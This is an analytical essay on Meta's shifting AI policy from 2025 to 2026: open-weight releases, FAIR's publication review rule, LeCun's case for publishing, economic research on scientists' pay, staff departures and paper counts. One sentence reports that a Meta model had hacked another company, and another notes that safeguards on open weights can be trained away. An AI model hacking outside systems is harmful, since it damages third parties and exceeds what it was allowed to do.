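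In 2025 Zuckerberg cited safety as a reason for care about releasing models, but in 2026 he cited it mainly as a reason to distribute them. A company can distribute a model in his sense by letting anyone use it through an app, while keeping the weights private. He treated open source as a further protection against centralisation, but promised only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". PPC Land pointed out that he had not specified a model, licence or date.

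PPC Land also pointed out that Zuckerberg compared one person having superintelligence with everyone having it, but did not discuss a world in which most people have some access and a few have much more. That outcome seems more likely, especially as he wanted Meta to sell extra computing power by auction. His cybersecurity example also assumes that defenders can repair systems as fast as attackers can exploit them. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the letter came days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company.

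Zuckerberg said Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model met them, though he acknowledged that Meta was still a "founder-controlled company". This commitment is more specific than anything in the 2025 letter. He was vaguer about biological and chemical weapons, writing that Meta should continue to reduce the risks and change its strategy if "harmful examples emerge". Waiting for harmful examples is risky with open weights because Meta cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

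Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and said the model met the thresholds in the company's risk framework. But in the same announcement, Meta directed developers to software for training the model further, which some could use to remove the safeguards.

The return to open weights makes it less likely that safety was Meta's main reason for closing its models. Muse Spark 1.2 was almost certainly more capable than anything Meta had in July 2025, when Zuckerberg called for care. Meta may have concluded that its safeguards had improved, or that its models were still well short of superintelligence, and either would be consistent with the earlier letter. But Zuckerberg gave an organisational reason, writing that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". Nolan suggested commercial motives, including regaining momentum, reassuring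 investors and standing out from closed American rivals. Zuckerberg also wanted American open models to beat Chinese ones. These motives explain the timing at least as well as any change in the risks.

Meta's reversal concerned weights and could leave the paper rule unchanged. The October announcement covers the model's size, the computers it runs on and its safety testing, but does not describe the data or methods Meta used to train it. A rival lab trying to train a better model would often learn more from those details than from the weights, so Meta can release a model and still have a competitive reason to hold back the research behind it.

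## The argument for publishing, and how it fares against the evidence

LeCun believes that a company which holds back its research will end up with worse research. He made the case in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), the same podcast interview in which he described FAIR's new priorities. It goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers overrate their own work when nobody outside the company examines it.
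2. Publishing makes them more careful, because other scientists will check what they did.
3. Long-term research may take years to reach a product, so the people doing it need some earlier reward.
4. Without one, they choose short-term projects.
5. A company that wants breakthroughs therefore has to let its researchers publish.

LeCun's career shows how long research can take to become a product. He joined AT&T's Bell Labs in 1988 and developed a system there for reading handwritten digits. According to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025), bank machines began using it in the mid-1990s and at one point processed 10 to 20 per cent of all cheques in the United States. A young scientist who had to keep such work secret for those years would have had little to show a future employer.

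The premises don't fully support the conclusion, though. Outsiders can criticize a company's work without a paper. Goldman (2025) reported in *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* that soon after Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, researchers complained of a rushed launch and possibly inflated test scores. They could test the model because Meta had released its weights. A company can also reward patience with money. But managers then have to decide which unfinished projects deserve the money, and if LeCun is right that people inside a company overrate its work, those managers will often choose badly.

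LeCun also claimed that FAIR's openness pushed Google and other companies to publish more. This is plausible, since the labs were recruiting the same people, but hard to check because Google's researchers were publishing before FAIR existed. Restrictions at one lab could also encourage restrictions at others. Google DeepMind's reported restrictions left unhappy FAIR scientists with one fewer open lab to join, which made a tighter rule less risky for Meta.

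LeCun had a commercial interest in the argument. He was founding Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which promised open research and would compete with Meta for scientists. By March 2026 AMI had raised $1.03 billion and had about a dozen employees, with LeCun as executive chair, according to *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on* (Oreskovic, 2026). Investors were evidently willing to fund a lab that planned to publish, although LeCun's reputation and his bet on world models probably mattered more to them than its publishing policy.

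### Does restriction cost a lab its people?

Economists have tried to work out what the freedom to publish is worth to scientists. Comparing salaries across companies doesn't settle it, because companies that allow publishing may also hire better scientists, who would earn more anywhere. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, got around this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers. He compared the offers made to the same person, which amounts to estimating *b* in this equation:

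salary offered = the scientist's own baseline + *b* × (whether the employer supports open science) + other factors

A biologist is equally able whichever offer she takes, so her ability can't explain why one company offers her more than another. Stern found that employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered them less money, even when he left out academic jobs. The result depended on comparing offers to the same person.

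The discount may understate how much scientists value this freedom. Researchers who take part in open science may hear about useful discoveries sooner, which makes them more valuable to the company and could raise their pay. Stern's estimate is the discount that remains after any such increase has offset part of it.

If scientists accept lower salaries in exchange for the freedom to publish, an employer that restricts publishing can compensate them with higher salaries. But Stern's measure combines the freedom to publish with the freedom to choose projects. FAIR's researchers reportedly lost some of both in 2025, so his finding applies better to the reorganisation as a whole than to the review rule alone.

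Scientists also differ widely in how much they care about publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Of those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give up publishing without extra pay, while some candidates would refuse to give it up for almost any amount of money. Candidates who considered themselves highly able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give it up.

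For *The Price of Silence*, an extended abstract, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their publishing rules. Some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. A company that restricts publishing could hire these people cheaply, but it would tend to get less able scientists, because abler scientists tended to care more about publishing. They conclude that companies are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish.

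This is the best support for LeCun's warning about talent, but it comes from people early in their careers answering hypothetical questions. None of them was weighing anything like the $100 million offers that Meta reportedly made in 2025.

Meta's best reply is that it can still hire. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz, a prominent researcher who had returned to OpenAI earlier in the year, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in August 2026. Meta can offer status as well as money. It reportedly made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist after he threatened to go back to OpenAI and signed paperwork to do so (Sherwood News, *Tension emerges between Meta’s AI teams*).

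But Metz and Zhao came from a company that already kept much of its work secret, so they had shown they could work under restrictions. Their hiring is weak evidence that FAIR can keep a specialist in robotics or computer vision who wants an academic reputation. Money also doesn't keep everyone. Andrew Tulloch, another well-known AI researcher at Meta, left in September 2026 after waiting for the company to launch its new open models and its Muse assistant (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*).

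Many researchers left FAIR well before the review rule, which weakens the departures as evidence for LeCun. Goldman describes several periods of trouble at the lab. In 2022 Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, and many researchers left. The first LLaMA paper came out in February 2023, and more than half of its 14 authors had left within six months. In September, The Information reported that many of the researchers had left after a fight over computing resources with another Meta team, whose rival model the company eventually abandoned. Two of them founded the French start-up Mistral AI, and Armand Joulin, a research director at FAIR, went to Apple. In January 2024 Meta put FAIR and its generative AI product team into a single group, which a former FAIR leader called a "blow".

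The LLaMA researchers had just published one of the best-known papers in the field, so the freedom to publish was not enough to keep them. It may have helped them leave, since investors and rival companies can see from a paper whom to approach. Sauermann and Roach similarly suggest that scientists who accept lower pay to build a reputation may later ask for more, or take that reputation to another employer. LeCun leaves this drawback of openness out of his argument.

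Departures after October 2025 are also hard to interpret, because that month's job cuts hit FAIR too and a list of people who left would mix resignations with layoffs. LeCun had several reasons to go. A useful test would compare resignations among FAIR scientists whose papers ran into trouble at the review with resignations among those whose papers passed easily. Meta has the records to do this but has not published them.

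Restricting publication probably makes some of the best scientists more expensive to hire and keep, but there is no good evidence yet that Meta's rule caused any particular group of them to leave.

### Did FAIR publish less?

There appears to be no reliable public count of FAIR's papers at the three main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) from 2024 to 2026, and the figures that do exist measure other things.

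Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* covers 5,275 accepted papers and lists the eight institutions with the highest totals. Google is third with 550 and the Chinese University of Hong Kong is eighth with 439. Meta is not on the list, and the overview gives no separate figure for FAIR. The totals also seem to count authors rather than papers, since China alone has 12,046. Google (2025) reported over 175 accepted papers of its own, which would fit with about three Google authors on each. Comparing Paper Copilot's figure for one company with another company's own count of its papers would therefore be badly misleading.

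Praas, Spanz and colleagues (*From Beijing to San Francisco*, 2025) analysed the affiliations on every accepted paper at the same conference. Their assessment of the previous year covered mainly papers chosen for talks or special attention, so comparing the two years can't show a trend. They also counted both affiliations when an author worked for both a university and a company. FAIR built much of its research on such joint posts, so one person's paper can count for both Meta and a university.

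Even a perfect count for NeurIPS 2025 would provide almost no evidence about the rule, because researchers submitted papers for the December conference in May, several months before The Information reported the change. ICML 2026, which took submissions in January, is a better place to start, although many of its papers would still describe projects that began under the old rules.

Meta can point to what it has released since the reported rule. SAM 3, which finds and outlines objects in pictures and video, and Omnilingual ASR, which transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages, both came out in November 2025, a few weeks after it. Researchers gave short talks on both at NeurIPS that December, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta AI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), which relays a post by Meta. Meta also demonstrated DINOv3, which learns from images without human labels, and UMA, a model of how atoms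 behave, but those had come out before the rule.

The November releases show that Meta had no general ban on sharing research. They are much weaker evidence that the review was harmless, because the teams must have done most of the work before the review began. Neither project would obviously help a competitor train a better chatbot, so a review aimed at commercially sensitive work would approve both and might still delay a paper on training large language models.

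FAIR's paper count can also fall without anyone blocking a paper. SAM 3 belongs to the Segment Anything project, which began at FAIR but had moved to another part of Meta. If a team moves and keeps publishing, FAIR's count falls while the public gets just as many papers. Job cuts would also reduce the count. FAIR had around 1,000 employees in early 2025, according to a Financial Times figure that Goldman cites, and losing even a tenth of them could easily hide the effect of a review.

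A better count would start with the people who worked at FAIR in September 2025 and track the papers of those who stayed at Meta, whichever team they joined. It would separate papers on language models from those on other subjects and compare the trend with similar labs. Even then, it would not show whether a paper came out six months late or without its most useful section, which are the most likely effects of the kind of review The Information described.

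### Does secrecy harm research?

The success of more secretive labs is the obvious objection to LeCun. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size or training data, and GPT-4 was still the leading language model of its day. Meta had one of the most open labs in the industry when ChatGPT appeared, and observers thought it had fallen far behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It is hard to see how those companies could have built such good models if secrecy ruined research.

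That is strong evidence that secretive labs can do good work, but LeCun's argument is mainly about projects that take many years. Improvements to a language model can reach users within months, so researchers soon learn whether their ideas work and get credit for them inside the company. LeCun would expect this kind of research to go well even in secret, but he worries about long projects like his own work on world models.

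The secretive labs also had plenty of published research to build on. The clearest case is OpenAI, which built on Google's transformer paper. A company can do very well by keeping its own results secret while others publish theirs. If every large lab did the same, each would have less to build on, though the harm might take years to show.

Computing power also complicates the comparison. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR got less of it than Meta's generative AI teams, and Meta would neither confirm nor deny this. When FAIR built a large language model in 2023, the model helped Meta catch up, and the researchers published a detailed paper on it. Meta's trouble with Llama 4 came two years later, under a product group. Openness therefore doesn't explain why Meta fell behind, although Llama 4 had too many other problems to prove the opposite.

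OpenAI's o1 is a more awkward case for LeCun because it counts against the strict claim that breakthroughs require publication. The company released it in September 2024 as a model trained to reason at length before answering. It was a real research advance, but OpenAI did not publish the full method. But only four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method for training a reasoning model, and much of the field learned from that paper.

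Safe Superintelligence, one of the companies Zuckerberg discussed buying in 2025, would be a closer test. Its founders set out to build superintelligence without selling other products first, so its researchers have neither early customers nor regular papers as rewards. But the company was founded only in 2024, so it is too young to settle an argument about ten-year projects.

Some evidence from outside AI favours openness. Sauermann and Roach point out that a significant number of firms actively encourage their scientists to publish, and they cite work, including research on drug discovery, suggesting that publishing can make a company's own research more productive. One likely reason is that scientists who publish stay in contact with others in their field and learn about new discoveries early. However, a successful drug company can also more easily let its scientists publish, so publishing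 may partly be a result of success.

Labs can also publish widely while holding back some sensitive work. Google had at least 175 papers at NeurIPS 2025, even though DeepMind had reportedly begun to delay publishing strategic work on generative AI. Meta could defend its rule on the same grounds if the review is quick and affects only a few sensitive papers. Most FAIR scientists would then still get the outside criticism and early reward that LeCun considers essential. The rule would most affect people working on Meta's largest models, whose work reaches products soonest.

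A more radical objection is that a company doesn't need a lab like FAIR. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer and researcher whose team lost its jobs in 2022, told Goldman that companies wanting fundamental research should give universities money "with no strings attached". He thought industrial labs should work closely with product teams, and said it would be "great if FAIR disappears". His proposal would move long-term research out of Meta and keep it open, but it would work less well for projects that need more computing power than a university can afford. Access to that power was one of FAIR's attractions. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research there in 2019, remembered it as a professor's job with far more computing power and much better pay, but he called that period a "honeymoon".

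LeCun's conclusion applies only to a company that wants breakthroughs from its own lab. Meta said in April 2025 that it wanted them, telling Goldman that FAIR's work would let it "tackle ambitious long-term research goals". Four months later, Wang assigned the lab to supply ideas for Meta's next large models.
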